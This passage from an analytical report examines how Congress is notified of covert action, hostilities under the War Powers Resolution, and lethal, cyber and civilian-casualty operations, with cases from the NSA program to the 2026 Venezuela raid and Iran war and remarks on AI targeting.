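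Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have raised his doubts with the other leaders who knew. But Rockefeller wanted advice on the law and the technology, and colleagues under the same restrictions were poorly placed to give it. Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, had also put her concerns in a letter to the administration, but she could not release it because it was classified. Voters could not have known about either leader's written objection while the program was secret.

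In March 2004, James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to approve the program's renewal after Justice Department lawyers concluded that parts of it lacked legal support. On March 10, Cheney and other officials called the eight leaders to an emergency meeting at the White House to tell them about the impasse. They invited nobody from the Justice Department. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later testified that the leaders had agreed the program should continue. Pelosi, Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, then the Senate Democratic leader, denied there had been any such consensus.

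Bush renewed the program the next morning without the Justice Department's approval. Comey and Robert Mueller, the FBI director, took their objections to him in person, and both were prepared to resign. Bush changed the program within a week. Comey and Mueller succeeded because they had lawyers who could examine the program and they could refuse to take part in it. The congressional leaders had heard only one side of the dispute, and they could not establish afterward what they themselves had said.

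Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA at the time, said that nobody in the many congressional briefings ever suggested stopping the program. He also insisted that top members were "kept well-informed all along the way", according to HuffPost's *Bush's Secret Spy Programs*. He may well have described the program's scope frankly, but the members' silence is weak evidence that they approved, because they could consult so few other people.

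### Whether a collection program qualified

In his January 2006 memorandum, Cumming argued that the administration had used the wrong procedure for the NSA program. Since 1991 the law had allowed officials to limit notice to the eight leaders only for covert action. They had to keep "the congressional intelligence committees" informed of other intelligence activities. The NSA program appeared to be intelligence gathering, which does not count as covert action, so limiting notice of it to the eight "would appear to be inconsistent with the law".

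He also wrote that administration officials could respond that even a general discussion of the program risked exposing sources and methods, and that committee leaders had accepted restricted briefings for years. He thought the argument about sources was only partly valid. In 1980 the Senate committee had accepted that officials might withhold "certain sensitive aspects" of a collection program in extremely rare cases, but it had not said that they could hide a program's existence.

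In a letter from the House Intelligence Committee (2006), Hoekstra accused the research service of bias and of speculating about practices it had not seen. He argued that the National Security Act requires the president and the committees to establish procedures for reporting, and that the briefings followed the practice they had developed. He also argued that the act does not require officials to brief every member, and that chairs routinely receive legally required reports on behalf of their committees.

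Hoekstra was probably right that telling a chair can count as telling the committee, but only if the chair may then tell the other members. Members who attended said officials had forbidden that. His argument about procedures has a similar weakness, because Congress appears to have intended each committee's full membership to set them, not the leaders alone, according to Rollins and Lange. Opinion did not divide strictly by party. Mike DeWine, a Republican senator, said at a hearing that February that the provision for notifying eight members applied only to covert action, Aftergood (2006) reported.

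### The CIA's interrogation program

After the September 11 attacks, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques". Interrogators put detainees in painful stress positions and deprived them of sleep, according to Human Rights First, an advocacy group. Accounts conflict about what Congress knew, partly because so few people attended the early briefings.

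After a five-year investigation, the Senate committee's majority found that the CIA first briefed the committee's leaders on the interrogation techniques in September 2002, after interrogators had used them. Republican members replied, in a passage quoted by the blog emptywheel, that the CIA had given the committee information in hearings, briefings and notifications since shortly after September 17, 2001. They pointed to CIA testimony from November 2001 that the majority's study cited.

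These statements can both be true, because a committee can hear that the CIA is detaining people without learning how it interrogates them. But in additional views that the Senate Intelligence Committee published with the study, Rockefeller wrote that the full committee received no information at all about the program until September 2006. That is hard to reconcile with the Republicans' account, unless he didn't count general testimony about detention.

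Both sides had reasons to present the record in their favor. John Brennan, before he became CIA director, told the committee's vice chairman that the original version of the study's summary was "not objective" and a "prosecutor's brief", according to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014). Chambliss, Burr and colleagues (2014), the Republicans who signed the reply, acknowledged that they had evaluated the study but had not investigated separately.

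Rockefeller's complaint does not depend on the exact dates. He wrote that he had become part of a "box checking exercise" that let the administration claim it had fully briefed Congress. As vice chairman he tried to start an investigation, but others blocked it. In 2005 he asked for more than 100 documents cited in an inspector general's report, and the CIA refused to cooperate. He knew the program existed but could not check the agency's claims about it. The committee's majority later found that officials had repeatedly assured Congress that the techniques were safe and produced intelligence available from no other source, and that neither claim was accurate.

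In October and November 2005, while Congress was considering limits on the treatment of detainees, the CIA briefed selected Republican senators who were not on the intelligence committee. The vice president's office directed the effort, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). If Rockefeller's date is right, the agency shared the secret with senators whose votes it wanted almost a year before it told the committee that oversaw it, so secrecy alone cannot explain that choice.

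It remained unclear whether the interrogation program was legally a covert action, which would have allowed notice to only the eight leaders. Hayden, who by then had also run the CIA, said in 2009 that the program "began life as a covert action". Dennis Blair, the nominee for director of national intelligence, had told the Senate that it was not covert action, though he added that he had not yet seen the classified facts. Secrecy News (2009) described the discrepancy as unresolved.

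### The 2010 amendments

In 2009 the House committee tried to end the arrangement. Its bill would have required officials to brief all members of both intelligence committees on covert action unless a committee decided to limit the briefing. The Obama White House threatened a veto and appealed to "a long tradition spanning decades of comity between the branches". Secrecy News pointed out that the tradition had begun only in 1980. The House then accepted the Senate's milder changes, which became law in October 2010.

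The U.S. Code, as amended, requires a president who limits notice to the eight leaders to put the reasons in writing. The president must also tell all members of the committees that the eight have received a finding or a notice of a significant change, and give them a general description of it. Within 180 days, the president must either give every committee member access to the document or submit a new statement explaining why the restriction is still essential.

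With these changes, ordinary committee members should at least know that something is being kept from them, and can press for more. But the description only has to be as detailed as the reasons for secrecy allow, so they may learn very little from it. The new statement of reasons goes only to the eight, although the Congressional Research Service described it as going to all committee members. The president can also renew the restriction every 180 days indefinitely.

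The amendments left the decision to limit notice with the president. No committee vote can override it, and no outside body checks whether the circumstances are extraordinary. Congress did not give the eight leaders a right to bring a lawyer or technical expert, and it did not regulate notice to the Gang of Four. A president could comply with every new requirement and still put a member of Congress in the position Rockefeller was in.

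### The argument from leaks

The case for telling fewer people is that each additional person could leak the information, and a leak before a raid can kill the people carrying it out. Panetta argued that when disclosure would put lives at risk, it may be prudent to tell only the committees' leaders. Officials may also disclose sooner if they can tell eight people, or four, instead of two whole committees. The NSA program offers some support for this, since the committees' leaders heard about it in the month Bush authorized it.

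Nobody has published a count of leaks by size of audience, so the evidence on leaks is thin. Officials kept the surveillance program from most of Congress for four years, but the New York Times still exposed it. The newspaper cited anonymous government officials, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Conduct Warrantless Electronic Surveillance to Gather Foreign Intelligence Information* (2006). The case shows that telling fewer members of Congress cannot protect a secret that many people in the executive branch also know, though it doesn't prove that briefing every committee member would have been safe.

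The argument is strongest for a single operation that will soon be over. It weakens when a program runs for years, as the surveillance and interrogation programs did, because the need to keep one night's raid secret is no reason to stop committee members from examining a settled practice. Sponsors of the 1980 law told the Senate that the full committees would eventually be informed. The Congressional Research Service could not establish whether the eight leaders have ever decided to inform them, or even whether presidents have consistently given the required explanations.

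Supporters also say that the eight leaders can complain to the president or use Congress's control of money, which is supposed to make up for the ban on telling colleagues. The CIA generally pays for a new covert action from its contingency reserve, which Congress replenishes each year, so the leaders could urge the committees not to refill it. To persuade them, however, the leaders would probably have to explain what the money was for, which is hard to do without breaking the ban.

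### Iran and Venezuela

The Trump administration told none of the eight before the raid that captured Maduro on January 3, 2026. They and members of key committees first questioned officials two days after the raid, in a closed session lasting several hours, according to Michigan Public. Before the attack on Iran eight weeks later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed the eight on a Tuesday. He then called all of them before the strikes began that Saturday and reached seven, according to a White House statement quoted by Roll Call. Officials briefed the armed services committees on Saturday morning.

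The attack on Iran was a far larger operation than the Venezuela raid, and a leak could have endangered many more troops. The administration still notified the leaders, which weakens the claim that it could not have trusted them to know about the raid.

Trump's fear of leaks also fits poorly with his own account of whom he consulted. A letter published by the Office of Senator Bennet (2026) asked why the administration had talked privately with oil companies, which the president said it did "before and after" the operation. The companies may have heard nothing about the raid. But if officials discussed Venezuela's future with them in advance, they could have discussed it with eight members of Congress too. The letter also asked when Trump had authorized the capture, and suggested that some agencies might have broken their duty to keep Congress informed about planning for regime change.

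Neither operation clearly fits the statute, because Section 3093 provides for notice to the eight only in covert action, and the government announced both operations openly. Jacobson (2026), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, nevertheless described advance notice to the eight as a longstanding practice for operations like the Maduro raid, supported by federal law. Notifying the eight of open military action has become customary, but a president can do so one month and not the next without violating that section. The use of force itself was subject to other duties, which are owed to Congress as a whole.

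The leaders got better notice of the Iran attack than they had for Venezuela, but they could do little with it. They had at most four days, with no vote scheduled and no power to stop the attack. Such a briefing is also a poor way to learn how software such as Maven chooses targets, how often it is wrong or what officers check before they approve a strike. Rockefeller could not assess a surveillance program alone, and an AI targeting system would be at least as hard for one legislator to judge. Even early and truthful notice provides little oversight if recipients cannot consult experts or act on what they learn.

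## Hostilities: the 48-hour report and the 60-day limit

The attacks on Venezuela and Iran also came under the War Powers Resolution. Congress passed it in 1973 over President Nixon's veto, after his administration had bombed Cambodia against the wishes of many members. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into fighting, and must end their involvement after 60 days unless Congress has authorized it. Presidents have mostly sent the reports, but when fighting has continued past 60 days, they have usually argued that the limit did not apply.

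### Three triggers and one clock

Section 4 requires a report when the president, without a declaration of war or other authority from Congress, does any of the following:

- sends US forces into hostilities, or into a situation where "imminent involvement in hostilities is clearly indicated by the circumstances"
- sends forces equipped for combat into another country
- substantially enlarges a combat-equipped force already in another country

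Only the hostilities trigger starts the 60-day clock. Troops equipped for combat may do no more than guard an embassy, so Congress had reason to want to know about such deployments but little reason to make them all end automatically.

The 60 days start when the president submits the report or when it was due, whichever is earlier, so a president cannot lawfully avoid the limit by not reporting. If Congress does nothing, the president must end the operation when the period expires, although he can take up to 30 more days to withdraw the troops if he certifies that their safety requires it. The Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Issues* (2025) states that the 60 days give Congress time to decide and do not authorize the fighting. It rejects the reading, common in news reports, that the president may fight freely during that period.

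The report goes to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate. It must explain the circumstances, the legal authority, and the expected scope and duration of the operation. These requirements don't cover how the forces choose their targets, so a president can report a war planned with Maven without mentioning the software. But the president must also provide "such other information as the Congress may request", and Congress could use that clause to ask about AI without passing a new law.

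The list also does not require the president to name the trigger. Presidents typically write that they are reporting "consistent with the War Powers Resolution", which avoids conceding that the law binds them and leaves the trigger unclear. On day 60, a president can then say that the report was about combat-equipped troops and never started the 60-day clock. The Congressional Research Service counted 168 reports through March 2017, and presidents have sent many more since. Only one of the 168 cited the hostilities trigger. President Ford sent it in 1975, after the operation to recover the *Mayaguez*, a merchant ship that Cambodian forces had seized, had already ended.

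This wording should make no legal difference, because the 60-day clock depends on whether a hostilities report was due, not on what the president called the report he sent. In practice, however, somebody has to establish that hostilities began, and the law does not define "hostilities".

### Two meanings of "hostilities"

The House committee that drafted the law said it chose "hostilities" because the word was broader than "armed conflict". The committee meant the word to cover "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" but there was a clear danger of fighting. In 1975, the State Department's legal adviser gave Congress a much narrower definition, under which US units had to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces".

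Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution*, whose writers oppose the war, argues that the committee's explanation should count for more than the State Department's narrow definition, under which hostilities can end whenever the shooting pauses. Congress passed the law over a veto, and the State Department offered its definition only afterward, on behalf of the branch that had tried to block the law. The argument is good, but the article concedes that Congress would be in a stronger position if it had put its own definition in the statute.

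### Libya in 2011

President Obama joined a NATO bombing campaign in Libya in 2011 without asking Congress to authorize it. His administration first reported the operation as hostilities. When the 60 days were up, it argued that what US forces were still doing no longer qualified, for four reasons taken together:

1. US forces had a limited mission in support of NATO.
2. They faced little danger, partly because there were no ground troops.
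3. There was little risk of escalation.
4. The United States was using limited force, mainly strikes on air defenses and occasional drone strikes.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which normally settles legal questions for the executive branch, disagreed, but Obama adopted the argument. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then approved legislation declaring that the operations, including strikes by unmanned aircraft, were hostilities. The Republican Speaker of the House, John Boehner, warned Obama that he would violate the law unless he obtained authorization or withdrew.

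The argument rested on a combination of facts, so a president who bombed from a safe distance but risked a wider war could not easily have relied on it. Still, three of the four reasons concerned how little the United States was risking or doing, and none concerned how many people its bombs might kill.

### The Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988

During the Iran-Iraq War, US warships protecting oil tankers in the Persian Gulf fought Iranian forces repeatedly over at least ten months. The Reagan administration treated each clash as a separate event and sometimes told Congress that it "considered the matter closed". If hostilities ended with each exchange of fire, the next exchange started a new 60-day period, so the limit was never reached.

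The administration's lawyers described the same events differently to the International Court of Justice, where the United States defended its attacks as proportionate by pointing to a "recurring pattern" of Iranian attacks. So the government treated the fighting as one conflict when justifying its use of force abroad, but as many when explaining to Congress why the force could continue.

Later presidents copied the method. The Obama administration filed almost weekly reports on strikes against Islamic State in late summer 2014, before it decided that a 2001 law authorized them. The Biden administration filed repeated reports on strikes against Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria. It also called its 2024 strikes on the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, "discrete", but announced that more would follow as necessary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strikes on Houthi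 Targets in Yemen Raise War Powers Issues* (2024).

Some strikes are separate, and a president who retaliates once and plans nothing further should not have to count that day toward the 60-day limit for another operation months later. But the argument that strikes are separate fails when the president has already said that he expects to strike the same enemy again. Splitting a conflict into episodes also means that each one needs its own report, so Congress may hear about the war more often even though it has less power to end it.

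### Boat strikes since September 2025

On September 2, 2025, US forces began killing people in the Caribbean, and later in the Pacific, on boats that the Trump administration accused of smuggling drugs. On September 4, the White House reported the first strike to Congress, so the 60-day limit fell on November 3. By November 2, the administration had disclosed 15 strikes that killed 65 people, according to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*.

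T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, had told a few lawmakers the week before that the law did not cover the strikes. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated* (2025) quotes a senior official's explanation that "even at its broadest" the law applied to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". Drones launched from ships were carrying out most of the strikes, and the people on the boats were too far away to hurt any Americans, so the administration did not consider the strikes hostilities.

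This argument goes further than Obama's on Libya, because the safety of US personnel seems to be enough by itself to rule out hostilities. Critics reply that the September 4 report makes sense only if the first strike counted as hostilities, since no combat-equipped troops had entered another country, and that the later strikes were of the same kind. They also note that the administration had told Congress that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels. If Congress chose "hostilities" as a broader term than "armed conflict", there can hardly be an armed conflict without hostilities.

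Earlier presidents had reported strikes that put few or no Americans in danger. Just Security cites President Clinton's cruise missile attacks on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, Obama's strikes on radar sites in Yemen in 2016, and Trump's own attacks on the Syrian government in 2017 and 2018. These examples are useful but not conclusive, because the operations were brief and reporting them as hostilities had no practical consequence for the president. The bombing of Cambodia is better evidence of what Congress meant. Clement Zablocki, a main architect of the law, said that the administration's insistence on bombing there as long as it liked had helped the bill. A Congress reacting to that bombing is unlikely to have meant to exempt air campaigns.

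The report did not give legislators the facts they wanted. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Jack Reed, its top Democrat, asked Hegseth in letters on September 23 and October 6 for the orders behind the strikes, any written legal opinions and a list of the groups the United States was supposedly fighting. They published the letters on October 31, and the committee said that day that it had received none of the documents. The Pentagon's press secretary said the same day that the Pentagon had made several of them available to the two senators and their staff that week, according to Roll Call's *WH*.

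In October, the Senate rejected a resolution to stop the strikes. Soon after the November deadline, it rejected one opposing an attack on Venezuela, and the House narrowly defeated a measure on the boat strikes in December. After the Maduro raid, Vice President JD Vance cast a tie-breaking vote to block another resolution on Venezuela (DeCamp, 2026, *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*).

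The strikes continued, and one on November 30, 2026 killed six people, according to Ceder's *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (2026). It was the 73rd strike the government had disclosed, and the campaign had killed at least 246 people, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). Southern Command, the military headquarters responsible, did not name the dead or give the exact location. After another strike a week later, CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* put the total at at least 248. About four-fifths of the disclosed strikes came after the date when the law, as written, required them to end.

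### Why the danger test would exclude much AI warfare

Armed forces buy uncrewed weapons largely to keep their own people out of danger. If hostilities exist only where US personnel are at risk, the law will cover less of what the military does as these weapons improve. A ship could launch armed drones from hundreds of miles away and keep replacing them for months. No matter how many people the drones killed, the 60-day limit would not start to run as long as the enemy could not reach the ship.

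Giving AI control of the drones would widen this gap. Remote strikes still require crews, who are limited in number and sometimes must work within an enemy's range. Autonomous weapons need fewer people nearby, and one operator might supervise many at once. The executive could then fight longer and on a larger scale without meeting the test for hostilities.

The danger test has some support in the text of the law, which applies when "United States Armed Forces are introduced" into hostilities. A lawyer could argue that an uncrewed machine is equipment, not armed forces, and that Congress was worried about Americans dying in a war it had not approved. But Congress was also protecting its power to decide whether the country goes to war, and a remote attack can start a war as easily as a crewed one. The other side may retaliate against Americans elsewhere, and Obama's lawyers did consider the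 risk of escalation.

The War Powers Resolution applies in the same way whether analysts plan a bombing campaign themselves or use AI that only recommends targets, such as Maven. The Iran war involved AI targeting on a very large scale, but it would count as hostilities even under the danger test, because Iranian missiles could reach US bases and Iran's attacks had killed US troops. The test exempts attacks on people who cannot shoot back, whether or not AI is used.

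The danger test would also weaken the duty to report. A drone strike at sea does not send combat-equipped forces into another country, so if it does not count as hostilities either, none of the three triggers in section 4 applies. Just Security warns that, because the fast procedures that let a single member force a vote on withdrawal also depend on "hostilities", the executive might argue that a resolution ordering forces out of hostilities does not cover remote strikes.

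### Iran and the ceasefire letter

The attack on Iran began on February 28, 2026. Trump reported it on March 2, so the 60-day deadline fell on May 1. On that day he wrote to Congress that he had ordered a ceasefire on April 7 and that there had been "no exchange of fire between United States Forces and Iran" since then. He concluded that the hostilities "have terminated". He also wrote that the threat from Iran "remains significant".

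Trump's March report had used the usual "consistent with" wording, but he admitted in the letter that hostilities had begun on February 28. This settled the familiar dispute over whether the 60-day clock had started, so his case now depended on the fighting having ended.

US forces were still enforcing the blockade of Iran's ports that began on April 13. A blockade is an act of war under international law, and Just Security notes that the Supreme Court and the executive's own lawyers have said so. On April 19 a US destroyer fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable it, and Marines seized it. Anderson (2026) points out in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* that the law does not require an exchange of fire, so it could apply even if firing on a merchant ship does not count as one. Section 4 also covers imminent involvement in hostilities, and the State Department's narrow 1975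 definition of that phrase includes any serious risk to US forces from hostile fire. With the blockade in place and Trump threatening to resume bombing, that risk clearly remained.

The letter soon became harder to defend. On May 4 the Navy began protecting commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and US forces shot down Iranian drones and missiles and destroyed six military speedboats. The next day General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. Hegseth called the mission "separate and distinct" from the war. Officials also described it as defensive, and earlier administrations had argued that forces are not "introduced" into hostilities when they are attacked on a lawful mission and shoot back. Trump suspended the mission after two days, but US and Iranian forces continued to exchange fire.

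On June 3, government watchdogs announced a legally required review of the war, while officials still maintained that hostilities were over. Gardenswartz and Bull (2026), in *Government watchdogs to review Iran war*, treated the announcement as an acknowledgment that the conflict had lasted more than 60 days. Other parts of the government were therefore treating the war as ongoing after the president had told Congress it had ended.

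The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to strengthen the ceasefire. On July 7, after Iran attacked commercial ships, US forces resumed their strikes. In his letter to Congress, Trump called the strikes "limited" and "defensive" but added that US forces stood ready to act until Iran stopped "being a threat", according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026). The letter was dated July 10, about a day after the 48-hour deadline, counting from July 7.

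The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026) reported that the letter opened a new 60-day window. IANS's *Trump's Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026) reported that senators of both parties soon questioned whether the administration was restarting the clock to get around Congress. The administration's best argument was that major combat had stopped for three months, much longer than the breaks between the Gulf clashes of the 1980s. But the blockade and exchanges of fire had continued through much of that period. On the day he signed the letter, Trump also declared that the ceasefire was "OVER", which would normally mean that the same war had resumed.

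Even with a new clock, the limit would have arrived around September 8. Congress still had not authorized the war. On December 7, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that the two countries were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start, and that the US blockade continued. Restarting the clock therefore cannot explain why the fighting was still going on in December, although it can explain why it resumed in July.

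### The votes on Iran

The War Powers Resolution lets individual members force votes on withdrawal, and Anderson counts eight failed attempts by opponents of the war in the two chambers by early May. The missed deadline changed at least one vote. Susan Collins, a Republican senator, switched sides on April 30, arguing that continuing past 60 days was unlawful. *Senate Fails To Advance Iran War Powers Resolution* (DeCamp, 2026) describes a majority in May that was gone by mid-June.

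Both chambers first agreed on a war powers resolution on June 23, when the Senate adopted one that the House had already passed. The White House said the resolution had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). It was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature and probably cannot bind him, because the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes in 1983. The next day Trump angrily criticized the vote in a meeting with Republican senators. The Senate then rejected a joint resolution, which would have been binding if it became law. Two Republicans who changed their votes said they wanted to give negotiations with Iran more room.

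In July, days after four US troops died in the region, the House voted again for withdrawal, according to Roll Call's *Resolution calling on Trump to end Iran war approved in House* (2026). It did so a third time in September, the same day the Congressional Budget Office estimated the war's cost at more than $38 billion through August 1, according to the Associated Press' *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026). In November, after the midterm elections, the Senate defeated another House-passed resolution, which contained an exception for forces needed to defend the United States, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026).

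| Date in 2026 | Chamber | For and against withdrawal | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | House | 213–214 | Failed | Anderson |
| April 30 | Senate | 47–50 | Failed | Anderson |
| May 19 | Senate | 50–47 | Passed a procedural step | DeCamp |
| June 16 | Senate | 47–48 | Failed on a procedural step | DeCamp |
| June 23 | Senate | 50–48 | Adopted the House's resolution | ABC News |
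| July 23 | House | 214–208 | Passed | Roll Call |
| September 15 | House | 220–204 | Passed | Associated Press |
| September 24 | Senate | 49–50 | Failed | DeCamp |
| November 19 | Senate | 48–51 | Failed | Project Euthyna |

Under the Constitution, a president who wants a war needs a majority in each chamber. The 60-day limit was supposed to preserve that rule by ending any war that Congress had not approved. Once the president treats the limit as irrelevant, opponents have to pass a law to stop the war. They need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, and the narrow votes of 2026 fell far short of that.

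### The constitutional objections

Presidents since Nixon have argued that parts of the law are unconstitutional. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and Nixon objected that the law would take away his authority without a vote in Congress. A fixed deadline also creates practical problems, because an enemy knows how long to hold out and members of Congress who want to avoid a difficult decision can end an operation by doing nothing. The extra 30 days protect troops as they withdraw, but they don't help a president who thinks the troops should stay.

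According to the Congressional Research Service, the law also lets a president start hostilities alone only to defend the country or its forces against an attack that creates a "national emergency". Read strictly, that would not cover even a quick rescue of American civilians abroad. Executive branch lawyers claim a wider power to use force in the national interest, as long as it does not amount to war in the constitutional sense. In a 1984 opinion that the Trump administration cited over the boat strikes, Theodore Olson of the Justice Department wrote that the executive had never accepted the law as a binding definition of the president's power to deploy troops.

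The objection to the 60-day limit is weaker, because the executive's own lawyers have often accepted that limit. In 1980 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that Congress could, as a general matter, impose one. In 1993 it said the limit would be constitutional in most circumstances. The Obama administration told Congress in 2011 that it was not challenging the law's constitutionality. Lawyers under George W. Bush suggested that a president might have exclusive power to meet a grave enough threat, but the administration never relied on that opinion.

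Trump has called the requirement to seek approval after 60 days "totally unconstitutional", but he did not make that argument in his letter of May 1. Anderson thinks presidents prefer generous readings of the law because openly defying it would invite a court case they might lose. No court has decided whether the limit is constitutional, so each administration can still raise the objection later.

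### What the reports leave out

Presidents have much less reason to resist the duty to report than the 60-day limit, which can force them to give up an operation. A short letter is a small burden and supports their claim to be open with Congress. Trump reported the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, the first boat strike and the start of the 2026 war, each within two days.

But the reports are often incomplete. In October 2023 a US warship shot down Houthi missiles and drones, but the Congressional Research Service found no public report on US forces' early clashes with the group. It concluded that Biden's later reports covered only "a fraction" of the relevant operations. By early May 2026, Trump had filed no public report on the blockade of Iran, the seizure of a ship on April 19 or the fighting in the Strait of Hormuz. A new report would have suggested that hostilities were continuing,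 or would have started another 60-day period.

Congress tried to close some of these gaps in 2023 with an amendment that requires a report after any incident in which US forces take part in "an attack or hostilities", even in self-defense, unless Congress authorized it or section 4 already covers it. A drone strike on a boat is an attack even if no American is in danger, and so would be a strike by an autonomous weapon. The requirement therefore covers remote warfare that the administration places outside section 4, but it does not start the 60-day clock.

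## Notices of lethal raids, cyber operations and civilian deaths

Other laws require the Pentagon to report particular kinds of military activity whether or not the War Powers Resolution applies. None mentions AI, but they cover how the military operates and whom it harms, so they are closer models for reporting on AI targeting than the rules for covert action or hostilities. All the reports go to the congressional defense committees.

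| Law | Subject of the report | Deadline | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 130f | Lethal or capture operations against specific people, operations in self-defense or in defense of foreign partners, and rescues of people held by hostile forces | 48 hours after the operation | None listed, but it covers only operations under Title 10 |
| Section 395 | Sensitive military cyber operations | 48 hours after the operation | Covert action, agreed exercises, and enemies the US is openly fighting |
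| Section 396 | Use of approved cyber weapons, and legal reviews of such weapons | 48 hours after use; quarterly for reviews | Covert action and agreed exercises |
| Section 484 | Military cyber operations of the past quarter | Quarterly briefing | Minor defensive operations |
| Section 1057 of the fiscal 2018 NDAA | Civilians killed or injured in military operations | May 1 for the previous year | The secretary may certify that publication would threaten national security |

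### Raids and strikes on specific people

Section 130f of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the secretary of defense to send the committees written notice of each "sensitive military operation". It does not list what the notice must contain and leaves the procedures to the secretary, who must tell the committees 14 days before changing them. If word of an operation leaks, the secretary must notify them immediately, as far as practicable. The secretary must also brief them periodically on the people and equipment assigned to these operations.

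Congress has repeatedly changed which operations it must be notified of. The original 2013 law left out theaters of major hostilities. In 2016 Congress set the 48-hour deadline and required notice of every lethal or capture operation that US forces conducted outside "a declared theater of active armed conflict". In 2018 it dropped that phrase and instead exempted Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq. It removed that exemption in 2021, so the requirement now applies in war zones too.

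The 2018 rewrite may also have narrowed the law. In the current text, the phrase "that targets a specific individual or individuals" appears to apply to operations by US forces as well as their foreign partners, whereas in the 2016 version it applied only to partners. The government could now argue that it need not notify the committees if US forces fired at a boat in the Caribbean without knowing who was on it. The 2016 wording would have required notice.

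The same wording would produce odd results for AI targeting. If software matches a man's phone to a list of wanted people and US forces kill him, the committees must receive notice within 48 hours. If the software ranks a thousand buildings and US forces bomb them all, section 130f requires no notice unless the forces acted in self-defense or to protect a partner.

The raid on Maduro was a capture operation against a named person, so the committees should have received written notice by about January 5. The law expressly covers captures, so it would be a strained reading to argue that troops helping with an arrest were not acting under Title 10. The fighting in the Strait of Hormuz in May also seems to require notice, since officials called the mission defensive. Outsiders cannot check whether the Pentagon sent either notice, because the law does not require it to publish them.

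### The annual report on civilian deaths

Congress passed section 1057 in 2017, on the same day the New York Times Magazine reported finding many more civilian deaths than the military acknowledged, according to Just Security's *Congress Steps Up Accountability for Drones Strikes and Other Military Operations*. The law requires the Pentagon to list every operation that caused confirmed or reasonably suspected civilian casualties. For each one, the Pentagon must give the date, place, type of operation and legal justification, and estimate how many civilians and enemy fighters it killed and injured. It must also report how it investigates, what it paid to families and why its figures differ from those of outside groups.

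The main text must be unclassified and normally public, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex. The *Reference Guide* from CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war, records that Congress strengthened the law in 2018, 2019 and 2022. The 2022 change added separate figures for men, women and children, and information on whether investigators interviewed witnesses or visited the site.

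Nothing on the list expressly covers how the military chose the target or whether software contributed to a mistake. The department's instruction on civilian harm says that assessments should identify causes, so the Pentagon may have some of this information, but the law doesn't clearly require it to inform Congress.

Compliance has varied. The first report gave only totals and left out combatant deaths, according to Human Rights First's *Pentagon Civilian Casualties Report Contains Glaring Gaps*. The report for 2019, which counted 132 civilians killed and 91 injured, arrived almost on time, and CIVIC (2020) praised it. The report for 2022 was due on May 1, 2023, but the cost statement on its cover dates from March 2024. The report for 2024 was about ten weeks late, reaching Congress on July 14, 2025, according to MilitarySpot's *DoD Releases 2024 Civilian Casualties Report* (2025).

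Outside groups have long counted more civilian deaths than the Pentagon. Garlasco, in *The US Undercounts Civilian Deaths Again*, called the Pentagon's figure of 12 deaths for 2021 a significant undercount compared with Airwars' data. For 2022, the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection With United States Military Operations* (2024) found no civilian casualties. The military had received 14 reports of possible harm in Iraq and Syria that year, 12 from Airwars, and rejected every one. The annual report also added 18 deaths from earlier years, so initial counts can rise later.

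### Strikes outside war zones

President Obama's Executive Order 13732, of July 2016, required an annual report on the number of strikes against terrorist targets outside areas of active hostilities, with estimates of the combatants and civilians killed. The order covered the whole government, so the report included CIA drone strikes, which a count of military operations leaves out.

The White House failed to comply when the Trump administration's first report came due in May 2018, according to Human Rights First. The duty to report rested on an executive order, so President Trump could revoke that part of the order alone, and he did so in 2019. In December 2019 Congress put a similar duty into law, but only until 2022. Section 1057 does not replace it, because that section covers military operations, and a CIA strike like the one reported in Venezuela in December 2025 would probably not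 count as one.

### The report for 2025

The Pentagon, which now also uses the name Department of War, sent Congress its 2025 civilian casualty report in August 2026, more than three months late. The *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (Department of War, 2026) attributes 153 civilian deaths to three airstrikes in Yemen in April 2025. The Pentagon had counted two civilian deaths for all of 2024, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The strikes were part of Operation Rough Rider, a campaign against the Houthis that lasted less than two months. Several outside groups also counted the dead.

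| Who counted | Civilians killed | Civilians injured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | 153 | 243 | Department of War |
| Mwatana for Human Rights, a Yemeni group | 208 | 341 | Costs of War's *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) |
| Airwars | At least 224 | Not given | Middle East Eye (2025) |
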